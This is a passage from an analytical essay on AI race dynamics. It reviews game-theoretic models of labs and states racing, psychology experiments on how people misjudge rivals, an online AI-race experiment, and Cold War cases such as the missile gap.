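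RAND's model allows either game. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less attention to risk. Coming first is worth A and coming second B. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for dangers such as uncontrolled AI or war. Countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of coming first, but a cautious country facing an accelerating one has only a chance x, which is less than 0.5. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) and a cost of c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

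(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and in a coordination game, which here amounts to a trust dilemma, if the cost is larger than the gain.

Suppose coming first is worth 10 more than coming second, and x is 0.3. The gain from accelerating is then 0.2 × 10 = 2. With a shared cost of 1, each country should accelerate whatever it believes about the other. With a shared cost of 3, it should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is above 2/3 (the gain divided by the cost). With a cost of 8, the threshold falls to 1/4. If the rival accelerates, accelerating is the best response for any value of c, because both countries incur c either way. The assumption that c is the same whether one or both countries accelerate is questionable, since two reckless projects are presumably more dangerous than one, and Abraham and colleagues list it among those that later work might change.

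Another model has many rounds, any of which may produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), and countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Countries can then show lasting restraint even where the one-round game is a prisoner's dilemma, if AGI seems distant enough and steady development earns more than rushing until then. A threat to accelerate forever if the rival ever does so can also help, but only if each country can detect what the other is doing.

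*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives the prisoner's dilemma more simply. Each side's security equals its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Slowing down for safety reduces a side's own capability without changing its rival's, so it always makes that side less secure, and beliefs about the rival cannot change the decision. But the formula omits the risk of a catastrophe that would harm both sides, which is the main reason a rational government might stop.

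Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put that catastrophe at the centre. In their model a state can pause or race, and a racer that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. They measure the cost of losing control in units of the benefit from winning safely. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win, their formulas give these results:

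| Cost of losing control, relative to a safe win | What a rational state does |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Races, whatever its rival does |
| Between about 1.6 and 8.9 | Pauses if its rival pauses, races if its rival races |
| Above about 8.9 | Pauses, whatever its rival does |

Misreading a rival's plans can change a state's choice only in the middle row. Doubling the uncertainty about what it takes to win lowers the two boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then gives less of an advantage. When one state is ahead, there can also be a case where the leader pauses and the laggard races, and a leader who feared this would be right about its rival.

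Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, making a voluntary moratorium more plausible. Their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls and the government safety institutes created in 2023 and 2024. This evidence shows growing concern, but it hardly shows that any head of state or chief executive puts the cost above 1.6 times the prize.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while risking a disaster that would hit both. In this model, low risk sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out.

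The disagreement is therefore largely about how bad a disaster would be, how likely racing makes it and how much a lead is worth. Nobody has measured any of these. Two chief executives may also estimate them differently, so that only one is in a trust dilemma. A leader who considers disaster unlikely would race even if he knew that every rival was willing to stop.

### When better information makes a race more dangerous

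Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that accurate information about rivals can make a race more dangerous. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

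They then solved for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone, under three assumptions about what the teams know. For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (e = 1), capability matters a lot (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
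| Moderate enmity (e = 0.5), capability matters little (µ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is safest in both rows because a team that does not know whether it is ahead or behind cannot tell whether it needs to take risks. Neither of the other two columns is always safer than the other. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When everyone knows everything, the stronger team takes risks whenever its rival is close. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity e, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a lead of 0.8 means a 20% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.2 means 80%.

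The same rule shows the harm in overrating a rival. A team that is ahead by 0.8 but believes it is ahead by 0.2 would run the 80% risk unnecessarily. Everyone would be safer if it learned its actual lead. But if the lead really is 0.2, accurate information would not reassure the team.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, objected that in this model the best performer always wins, whereas research involves luck. They kept most of the set-up for two states but gave the weaker performer a chance. How much of a chance depends on what they call decisiveness, m. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, then state 1 wins with probability

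e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718… and has nothing to do with enmity. A state that is ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20.

Learning a rival's capability can then have either of two effects. If states learn that they are far apart in capability, they compete less, because the leader can be careful without much risk of losing and the laggard has little to gain from reducing safety. If they learn that they are close, they cut safety sharply. In the main example Emery-Xu and colleagues simulate, the second effect is stronger only when m is above about 6, so below that value public information is safer than private information.

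They expect decisiveness to be low when a technology needs an unforeseen idea and high when it improves on something that already works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much better idea of what the bomb required, and they hurried to build it. If labs can now build better AI mainly by applying a known recipe with more computers, openness about capabilities may be more dangerous than it was ten years ago. Nobody has estimated decisiveness for AI, though, so a leader could misjudge it. A leader who wrongly thinks small leads decide everything will cut more corners than one who judges decisiveness correctly.

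Falling behind can also make a competitor more reckless. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that can see each other's level of knowledge. In each period a state can deploy the technology or wait until it understands it better, and a more powerful version is more likely both to win and to cause a disaster. The laggard risks deploying if enmity is high and its inferior technology has a decent chance of settling the contest (roughly, if the product of the two exceeds a threshold). In one example, the laggard's attempt carries an 11% risk of disaster, but if it caught up, it could deploy something equally powerful at a 1% risk, so the situation is safer when the two states are level. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is too far behind to have a realistic chance of winning, it waits, and the danger rises when it catches up.

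Participants in a laboratory race also chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, according to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

### Correcting a mistake can speed up a race

These results suggest that better information may not always slow AI leaders down. Suppose a lab called Alder thinks its rival, Birch, is a year behind, and plans ten weeks of testing. Alder then hires an engineer from Birch, learns that Birch is only three weeks behind, and cuts the testing to two weeks. Alder's earlier belief was wrong, but it kept the public safer because it left more time for testing.

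Emery-Xu and colleagues see a similar pattern in the space race. Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the American government underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower did not make speed a high priority. The United States was in fact close behind, and after Sputnik it hurried to launch its own satellite within four months.

The effect of learning that a rival is further ahead than expected is harder to predict. A laggard might give up, as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, or gamble, as in Stafford and colleagues', depending on its hostility and the quality of what it already has.

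Errors about the technology can also protect people. Stafford and colleagues find that reducing the risk of a powerful technology can increase the total danger, because states that had held back start to use it. They calculate that when enmity is fairly low, both sides always deploy their strongest version once the risk per attempt falls below about 17%, while a laggard may hold back if the risk is slightly higher. A laggard who thought the risk was 19% when it was 16% might therefore be more cautious than one who knew the truth.

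These results don't make secrecy a good policy in general. No agreement binds the competitors in these three models, and the value of information changes when competitors are trying to keep one. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms whose new capabilities stay hidden from the public for a while. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can gain by cheating before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break an agreement to go slowly. A disclosure that would frighten Alder in a race without an agreement might reassure it under one, because it would show that Birch was keeping to the terms.

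### What the models leave out

The largest omission in these models is uncertainty about rivals' intentions. Armstrong and colleagues, Emery-Xu and colleagues, and Stafford and colleagues all examine what happens when competitors know more or less about capabilities. They assume everyone knows the level of enmity, which is the harm each side would suffer if the other won. In a real race, competitors largely have to guess at enmity because it depends on what the rival would do after winning.

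Armstrong and colleagues' formulas can be used to calculate how much such a guess matters. When two teams know nothing about capabilities and µ is 1, the safety level is 1/(2e), up to a maximum of 1, where e is enmity. Both teams are perfectly safe at an enmity of 0.5, but the risk of disaster is 50% at an enmity of 1. If each team believed that the other's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe, when it would really be half as bad, that error would account for the whole risk. Correcting this kind of error never increases the risk in the model, because lower enmity never does.

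Doubts about a rival's care for safety have a similar effect, even between rivals who hardly dislike each other. In the same model, winning is worth a team's own safety level, s, and losing is worth the rival's safety level times 1 − e. If e is 0.2 and both teams have a safety level of 0.9, winning is better than losing by 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.18. If one team wrongly believes that the other's safety level is 0.3, the difference it perceives is 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.66, more than three times as large.

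*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) is an exception because it models intentions. One state is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI and knows whether it is restrained or aggressive. Its rival does not know, and must decide from a signal whether to start a preventive conflict. The rival can therefore be uncertain about intentions, but players in such games usually begin with the correct odds and revise them by Bayes' rule, so a signal can mislead them by chance but they are not systematically biased. These games do not represent the executive who believes 0.5 when the truth is 0.8. Abraham and colleagues also exclude this kind of error by assuming that both countries see the benefits and risks alike, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs about how much harm a disaster would do to future work.

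Most of these models also have only two players, which makes restraint look easier than it is. With the payoffs in the first table, suppose a single racer is enough to leave a cautious lab with 0. If the lab has five rivals, each independently 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all five do so is 0.9⁵, or 59%. That is below the 2/3 threshold, so even a leader who correctly believed that each rival would probably hold back would still race.

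## Experiments on how people judge and answer a rival

Players in formal race models usually weigh evidence about each other without bias. Psychologists and political scientists have tested whether real people do. They typically give people accounts of what somebody did that differ in one detail, such as whether he had a choice or which side he belongs to. If people's judgements change more than that detail justifies, they are misreading him, but it is often hard to say how much change would be justified.

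### Judging people who had little choice

In the spiral model, each side attributes its rival's build-up to the rival's character and overlooks the pressure the rival is under. An attribution error is explaining someone's conduct by their character or aims when their circumstances explain it better. Gilbert, a psychologist who reviewed the research, says that observers should not infer that a person was inclined to behave a certain way if an outside force was strong enough to produce the behaviour, but that people do so anyway.

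The classic experiment used essays about Fidel Castro. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay that either defended or attacked Castro's Cuba. The students had to estimate the writer's true opinion on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour). Some learned that the writer had chosen which side to argue, and others that an instructor had set the side in an exam question. Their average estimates were:

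| | Essay defends Castro | Essay attacks Castro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Instructor set the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

The gap halved, so the students did take the instructor's role into account. But an assigned essay is weak evidence of its writer's opinion, so the gap should have nearly disappeared.

Jones and Harris had mainly been testing a different idea, and they worried that some students had not understood the instructions, so they repeated the experiment with 97 students and presented the essay as a debater's opening statement. Students who read an assigned defence of Castro understood that the debater had little choice, rating his freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. They still judged him more favourable to Castro, rating his opinion at 41.3, against 23.7 for debaters whose captain had told them to attack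 Castro. Students who had just written an assigned essay themselves were no better at allowing for the debater's lack of choice. In a third experiment, listeners heard a tape on which a speaker received a list of ready-made arguments before speaking for or against racial segregation, and they too took the speech as a sign of his views.

It can be reasonable to draw some conclusion about a writer from an assigned essay. Jones and Harris point out that a good argument may show that the writer already knew the case well, and that a debater who hated his side could have left the team. The same complication arises when lab leaders judge a rival. Suppose Birch releases a model early because its lenders insist on it, and Alder's chief executive knows about the loan. He should blame the lenders for most of the haste, but Birch chose to borrow from them. The experiments suggest that he would make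 some allowance for the loan, but too little.

### Which findings have held up

The essay result has held up when repeated with more people, unlike many well-known results in psychology. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) gave 7,197 people an essay for or against the death penalty and told them that the writer had not been allowed to choose a side. On a scale from 1 (against) to 15 (in favour), readers rated the writers' own views at an average of 10.98 when the essay was in favour and 4.45 when it was against. The difference is 1.82 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychological experiment. The same project also tested the claim that hard-to-read type makes people reason more carefully. It found almost no effect, whereas the original experiment had found one of about 0.6 standard deviations.

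They also found that readers drew stronger conclusions from essays they thought persuasive. This fits Jones and Harris's suggestion that a well-argued case looks sincere. If a lab defends its pace skilfully, rivals could take a justification written for investors as a statement of what the lab really wants.

Studies give much less support to a related claim, that people explain their own behaviour by circumstances and other people's by character. Textbooks taught this for decades, and the spiral model depends on this double standard. Bertram Malle's 2006 meta-analysis combined 173 published studies of this actor-observer difference and found an average effect between −0.02 and 0.10 standard deviations, which is practically zero. The difference appeared when people explained bad events but was reversed when they explained good ones.

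A rival's build-up is bad news for the side that has to respond, so it may be one of the cases where the double standard holds. That would support the spiral model, but less strongly than the textbooks implied. The experiments give good evidence that people underrate the pressures on others, but much less evidence that people are consistently more generous to themselves.

The spiral model also requires a second-order error, in which a leader thinks his rival can see that he means no harm. The economist Bryan Caplan's post *Kahneman and Renshon on Hawkish Biases* quotes a chapter by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon, which describes how people who know their own intentions are good overestimate how visible those intentions are to others. Alder's leaders, for example, have heard every safety argument in their own boardroom and may forget that Birch's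 leaders heard none of them.

In Hodder's *Willing to War* (2007), Renshon describes an experiment in which making people more aware of attribution error "had the effect of making the bias more pronounced". This is only one experiment, but it is a reason to doubt that a training course would stop lab leaders from making the error.

### The same proposal from the other side

In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) tested whether people think less of a proposal because their opponent made it, an effect called reactive devaluation. Israelis and Palestinians judging a peace plan are in a situation more like that of rival labs than the students in the Castro essay experiment were, because the essay's writer was a stranger to the students and nothing depended on their opinion of him.

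In their first study, Maoz and colleagues showed Israeli Jews a real plan that the Israeli side had written. Those who believed the Palestinians had written it liked it less than those who believed it came from their own government. In the second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both thought less of a Palestinian plan when they believed it came from the other side. Jewish "hawks", unlike Jewish doves, even judged a proposal to be relatively bad for their own people and good for the adversary when they attributed it to their own government, which was dovish at the time.

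People's opinion of a concession can depend on how the other side responds to it, as well as on who proposed it. In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to a concession*, Israeli Jews read a news report that Israel had offered a concession and that the opponent had either accepted or rejected it. Their opinion of the concession depended on which response they read about.

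Some of this suspicion is rational. Suppose Alder thinks a joint pause in training is as likely to favour itself as to favour Birch. Birch would propose the pause with probability 0.8 if it favoured Birch, and with probability 0.2 if it favoured Alder. When Birch does propose it, Alder should lower the probability that the pause favours Alder from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

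The Israeli participants may have reasoned similarly. Most people cannot work out all the consequences of a peace plan, and the opponent's support for it is a clue. The experiments therefore show that people judge a proposal partly by who made it, but not that doing so is always a mistake. Mistaken or not, Alder will resist a pause more if Birch suggests it than if a university or a regulator does, because Alder can learn less from their support about who would gain.

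### Whether groups correct their members

A chief executive's board, deputies and lawyers might catch his mistakes. Joshua Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne tested this with three large group experiments in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022). They compared people deciding alone with groups of equals and groups that had a leader, and studied three biases that can make conflict more likely.

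Reactive devaluation was one of these biases, and another was the intentionality bias, a tendency to see harm as deliberate. The philosopher Joshua Knobe demonstrated it in 2003 with a story about a company chairman who starts a new programme for profit and says he does not care how it affects the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of people said that the chairman had harmed it intentionally. When it helped, only 23% said that he had helped it intentionally, although his attitude was the same in both versions. A lab leader with this bias would see malice in the side effects of a rival's ordinary business. If Birch bought so many chips that Alder could not get any, Alder's leader would conclude that Birch had bought them to keep Alder from getting any.

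The last was a tendency to take bigger risks when facing a loss. A person who would turn down a gamble after a good year may accept it after a bad one, hoping to recover the loss.

Kertzer and colleagues found that groups were just as biased as individuals. Having a leader made no significant difference. Diverse groups showed similar biases to uniform ones and were slightly more likely to fail to agree. In the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Wayne says the work challenges the idea that groups are a "panacea" for bad decisions. Kertzer applied the result to the war in Ukraine. He thought Vladimir Putin might take greater military risks because the invasion had gone worse than Putin expected, and that deliberating with others would probably not have restrained him.

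The participants in these groups all started with the same information. A member of a real board may know something the chief executive does not, for instance because she used to work for the rival. Discussion could then correct a false belief even if it left everyone's biases unchanged. An attribution error shared by the whole board would be much harder to remove.

### Leaders and business competitors

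Nearly all of these experiments used students or members of the public. There is little evidence that experienced leaders do better, though they might because they have more practice and more to lose. In *The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining* (2014), LeVeck and colleagues recruited 102 people from government and business who averaged 21 years of experience in international diplomacy or policy. The recruits played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. They rejected low offers more often than students and the public did, and those with the most experience made the highest demands.

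Rejecting a low offer costs money in a single game, but it is a sensible habit for someone who will negotiate again, so the result does not prove that leaders have worse judgment. It is still evidence against the idea that experience makes people calmer when a rival treats them badly. Elizabeth Saunders similarly argues in *No Substitute for Experience* (2017), a study of presidents and their advisers, that experience can have both good and bad psychological effects on people who make decisions about war.

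Leaders may also be overconfident, which can make people compete harder without making them afraid. Caplan's post describes a war game that Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues ran in 2006 with people from around Cambridge, Massachusetts. Before playing, participants ranked themselves against the other players. The researchers found a link between overconfidence and attacking.

In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo found something similar in a business setting. Each player decided whether to enter a market with room for only a few. The highest-ranked entrants shared $50, and every entrant below them lost $10. With room for four, the entrants as a group would break even if nine entered and lose money if more did. Chance determined the ranking in some rounds, and players' scores on puzzles or trivia questions determined it in others.

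More players entered when skill decided the outcome. They predicted the number of entrants fairly well and often expected entrants as a group to lose money, but thought they themselves would make money. Excess entry was greatest among people who had volunteered after hearing that skill would matter. They seem to have overlooked that the other players had volunteered for the same reason.

The founders of AI companies are also self-selected. If they make the same mistake, too many will enter the race, each overrating his own team. Correcting that belief might persuade a weak lab to drop out. But the players underrated their competitors, whereas leaders who race out of fear would be overrating theirs.

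Edward Zajac and Max Bazerman drew on this kind of psychology to explain business failures in *Blind Spots in Industry and Competitor Analysis* (1991). They argued that managers often make decisions without considering how competitors will respond. An industry can then build far too many factories because each company plans for growing demand without considering that its rivals may do the same. Their article is an argument rather than an experiment. If the argument applies to AI, some spending on data centres comes from ignoring rivals' plans rather than misreading them.

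### An experiment designed as an AI race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran the experiment closest to the labs' situation and published it in July 2026 as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to act for a company in a technological race. Their main analysis covers 338 people, 44% of them South African and 11% Polish.

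In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The round also paid each player a small amount in experimental money, of which 100 units were worth £2:

| Your choice | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the game ended, the company with the most steps won 100 units, or both received 50 if they tied. A winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds played Unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. The losing company did not face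 this risk.

These rules strongly reward being slightly less safe than the rival. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, the expected length, and the rival always plays Safe. A player would earn on average:

| Plan | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

A single Unsafe move is enough to win outright, so it is very profitable even when the maximum risk is 90%. If the rival also plays Unsafe once, the companies are level again and each has a reason to repeat it. But if both play Unsafe for nine rounds, each earns on average about 27 units at a maximum risk of 60% and 7 at 90%, compared with 59 if both always play Safe.

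Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and neither came true. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected people's attitude to risk to affect how often they played Unsafe, but did not predict the direction. To measure this attitude, they had each participant choose one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. The choice did not predict how participants played.

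The researchers added the group with a 10% maximum risk later and collected its data in a separate period. Its members chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time. (The caption of the paper's main chart reverses this difference.) Of the group's 97 members, 67 were South African, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60% group. After the researchers adjusted for nationality and other differences between participants, the effect of the maximum risk was no longer statistically significant.

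### How players answered a rival's Unsafe move

Fernández Domingos and Han found, in analyses they had not planned in advance, that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The log-odds coefficients in their two fullest statistical models were 0.61 and 0.64, so a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 (e^0.61) or 1.9 (e^0.64). This would raise a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to about 65%.

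That estimate applies to players who had just played Safe themselves and were in an average position in the race. The estimate was smaller in the preregistered model, which allows some pairs to be generally less safe than others. In that model, the coefficient was 0.28, which multiplies the odds by 1.3 and would raise a 50% chance to 57%. It narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the larger estimate may therefore reflect pairs in which both players were fairly reckless throughout, rather than one player responding to the other.

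The evidence that falling behind made people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, being one step further behind multiplied the odds of playing Unsafe by about 1.3. This effect was barely significant in one of the two fullest models and not significant in the other. Among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the pattern was reversed, and those further ahead were somewhat more likely to play Unsafe again. Because players fall behind only when their rival has played Unsafe more often than they have, the effect of being behind is hard to separate from the effect of the rival's earlier moves. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these associations as causal.

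Even a firm result would not have been about misperception, because both players saw the rival's move, earnings, position and accumulated risk after every round. A player who answered an Unsafe move with one of his own had usually understood the situation correctly. The experiment shows how people react to a rival who really is racing. At most, it suggests that if Alder wrongly believes that Birch has cut its testing, Alder will probably react as these players did to a real Unsafe move.

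A survey at the end asked players whether they had expected their competitor to choose Safe or Unsafe more often, and why. Comparing their answers with what the competitor did could show whether players were too suspicious, although expectations recalled after the race are unreliable. The researchers plan to leave the written answers out of the data they release.

The dangers also differ from those in AI. A setback harmed only the winner who had taken the risk, whereas an accident with a powerful AI could harm everyone, including cautious labs. Real executives who feared such an accident might hold back more than these players did, or they might race harder if they thought a careless rival was about to cause one.

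### Races in which players can be misled

Other experiments do mislead their players. To see the effect of a false report, suppose that Alder and Birch both begin with Safe and then copy each other's previous move. Fernández Domingos and Han included this strategy in a model of their results and called it Conditionally Safe. If every report is accurate, neither company ever plays Unsafe.

Now suppose that Alder once receives a false report that Birch played Unsafe. Alder plays Unsafe in the next round, and Birch, not knowing why, copies it in the round after. By then Alder has seen Birch play Safe and has gone back to Safe. The two take turns playing Unsafe until another false report leads either to both playing Safe or to both playing Unsafe. In the long run, each company will play Unsafe half the time, however rare the false reports are.

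A more patient strategy avoids most of this trouble. If 5% of reports are wrong and Alder retaliates only after two Unsafe reports in a row, a given pair of consecutive Safe moves will both be misreported as Unsafe only 0.25% of the time. But a rival who noticed Alder's patience could play Unsafe every other round and face retaliation only when one of the Safe rounds in between was misreported.

People seem to work out for themselves that patience helps when they can't be sure what a partner did. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2019), Masaki Aoyagi, V. Bhaskar and Guillaume Fréchette had students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some players saw their partner's moves exactly, and others received reports that were sometimes wrong. Cooperation survived in both cases because players with unreliable reports were slower to punish.

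Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber studied mistaken impressions of intentions in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012). A computer reversed a player's chosen move with a probability of up to one in eight. A partner who saw a harmful move could not tell whether it was deliberate. When cooperation paid well enough, many players let a first offence pass and went back to cooperating after a dispute.

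In *It's the Thought That Counts* (2015), the same three researchers then let players see what their partner had meant to do. Cooperation rose to about the level of games in which no moves went wrong. This is the most direct experimental evidence that uncertainty about intentions can cause conflict by itself, and that removing it can end the conflict. But cooperation was worthwhile in this game, and players saw their partner's intentions perfectly, which no lab could hope to do with a rival.

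The players in these experiments also knew how often mistakes would happen, whereas a lab leader does not know how often his information about a rival is wrong. A leader who never considers that it might be wrong will retaliate sooner than the players did. A player can also lose much more by being patient in a race than in an ordinary repeated game. If he ignores one Unsafe move in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, he loses a little money in that round. Under the rules of Fernández Domingos and Han, he falls half a step behind, and a player who finishes half a step behind loses the whole prize.

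Simulation games give up this precision to include more of the real world. In Intelligence Rising, participants play governments and AI companies through several years of an imagined future, making deals and directing research. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues drew on 43 of these games in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2025). The facilitators reported that races were destabilising and that players often reached international agreements, though these did not always last. They also reported that cybersecurity mattered a great deal and that unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

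Such games can show unforeseen ways a policy might fail. They are poor evidence about how often real leaders would misread each other, because the people running them decide which actions are possible and how dangerous the technology is, and then interpret what happened. Nobody has run the games as a controlled experiment, with some groups receiving accurate intelligence about their rivals and others receiving false alarms. Comparing how soon each group abandoned its safety work would measure the effect of misperception much more directly than any experiment so far.

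## Historical cases of states that misjudged a rival's weapons programme

Participants in laboratory experiments on racing have only a few pounds at stake, while governments have had far more. Archives sometimes let historians compare what a government believed about a rival's weapons with what the rival was building. In several of the best-known cases, governments were badly wrong, either fearing weapons that did not exist or missing real ones. Learning the truth did not always slow the race.

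### The feared German bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled from Hitler quickly saw the danger. Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. It had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, as Albert Einstein mentioned in his August 1939 letter to President Roosevelt. These signs were roughly what outsiders would have expected to see if Germany were building a bomb, but they did not prove that it was.

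Germany never made an all-out attempt to build an atomic bomb. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl explain in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and German physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The United States went ahead with the Manhattan Project, which consumed about 0.4% of its gross domestic product in 1944.

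By early 1944, British intelligence had largely concluded that Germany had no large atomic bomb project, but the American leaders of the US project kept assuming that it did. In November 1944, American investigators in Strasbourg read captured papers that confirmed the British conclusion. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory designing the American bomb, around the end of that year, after hearing that the Germans had given up. He is the only scientist known to have resigned for such a reason. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August.

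Fear of Germany started the Manhattan Project, but by 1945 there were other reasons to continue it. The government wanted to end the war with Japan, some officials were thinking about the Soviet Union, and many scientists wanted to see whether the bomb would work. Similarly, an AI lab that sped up because of a false alarm might, by the time it learned the truth, have investors and half-built data centres that depended on its speed.

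The German physicists made the opposite mistake and assumed that they were ahead. When they heard about Hiroshima as prisoners in an English country house, several of them at first refused to believe it.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, foreign observers counted a surprising number of new long-range bombers. In the usual account, the same planes flew past, circled out of sight and flew past again. American analysts later forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 800 heavy bombers by 1960, and Congress gave the Air Force extra money for bombers of its own. American U-2 spy planes began photographing Soviet airfields in July 1956 and found few of the bombers. In 1960 the Soviet Union had fewer than 200.

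In August 1957 the Soviet news agency announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and that autumn the Soviet Union launched the first two satellites. American intelligence agencies judged that the missile programme had "an extremely high priority" and might already be a crash effort. The CIA (1975) dates the missile-gap controversy from that judgement. It attributes the dispute to a large gap in information, which spies, intercepted communications and photographs closed only in late 1961.

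Until then, analysts had to guess the size of the Soviet programme. In one forecast, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, they considered three possibilities. In the two larger ones, the Soviet Union would have enough missiles by the start of 1961 to threaten the bases of America's nuclear bombers. *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* describes newspaper reports that went further, claiming that the Soviets had hundreds of ICBM launchers ready and the United States had none. John F. Kennedy made the reported gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

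The estimates for 1961 show how widely informed people could differ about a simple number:

| Who was counting | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies' joint estimate, June | 50–100 |
| Range of views among the agencies, early September | "a few" to 125 |
| Air Force intelligence, dissenting in September | about 50 |
| Agencies' joint estimate, September | 10–25 |
| Daniel Ellsberg, in his 2017 memoir | 4 |

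The range of views comes from a memorandum of 6 September in the State Department's records, which called the June figure "probably too high". The revised estimate is the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Its declassified text gives a figure of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, although Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser, wrote that the estimate was exactly four missiles, and Belfield and Ruhl repeat his figure. The United States had about forty missiles, so it was ahead on either count.

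Soviet ambitions were real, and the analysts had mostly misjudged their timing. In September they concluded that Soviet leaders had decided around 1958 to build only a few of their first, cumbersome ICBMs and wait for a better one, but they still thought Moscow wanted several hundred launchers. Soviet propaganda had encouraged the mistake by cultivating an image of great strength. The analysts had been about right on the shorter-range missiles aimed mainly at Europe, for which the June and September estimates both gave about 250 to 300 launchers.

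Kennedy had already sped up American missile programmes in the spring of 1961. The September estimate did not reverse this, and the United States eventually fielded 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In October his administration announced that America was ahead. The correction calmed the Americans somewhat, but it also made the Soviets' weakness public. Many historians count the imbalance among Nikita Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba a year later.

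### Mistaken sprints

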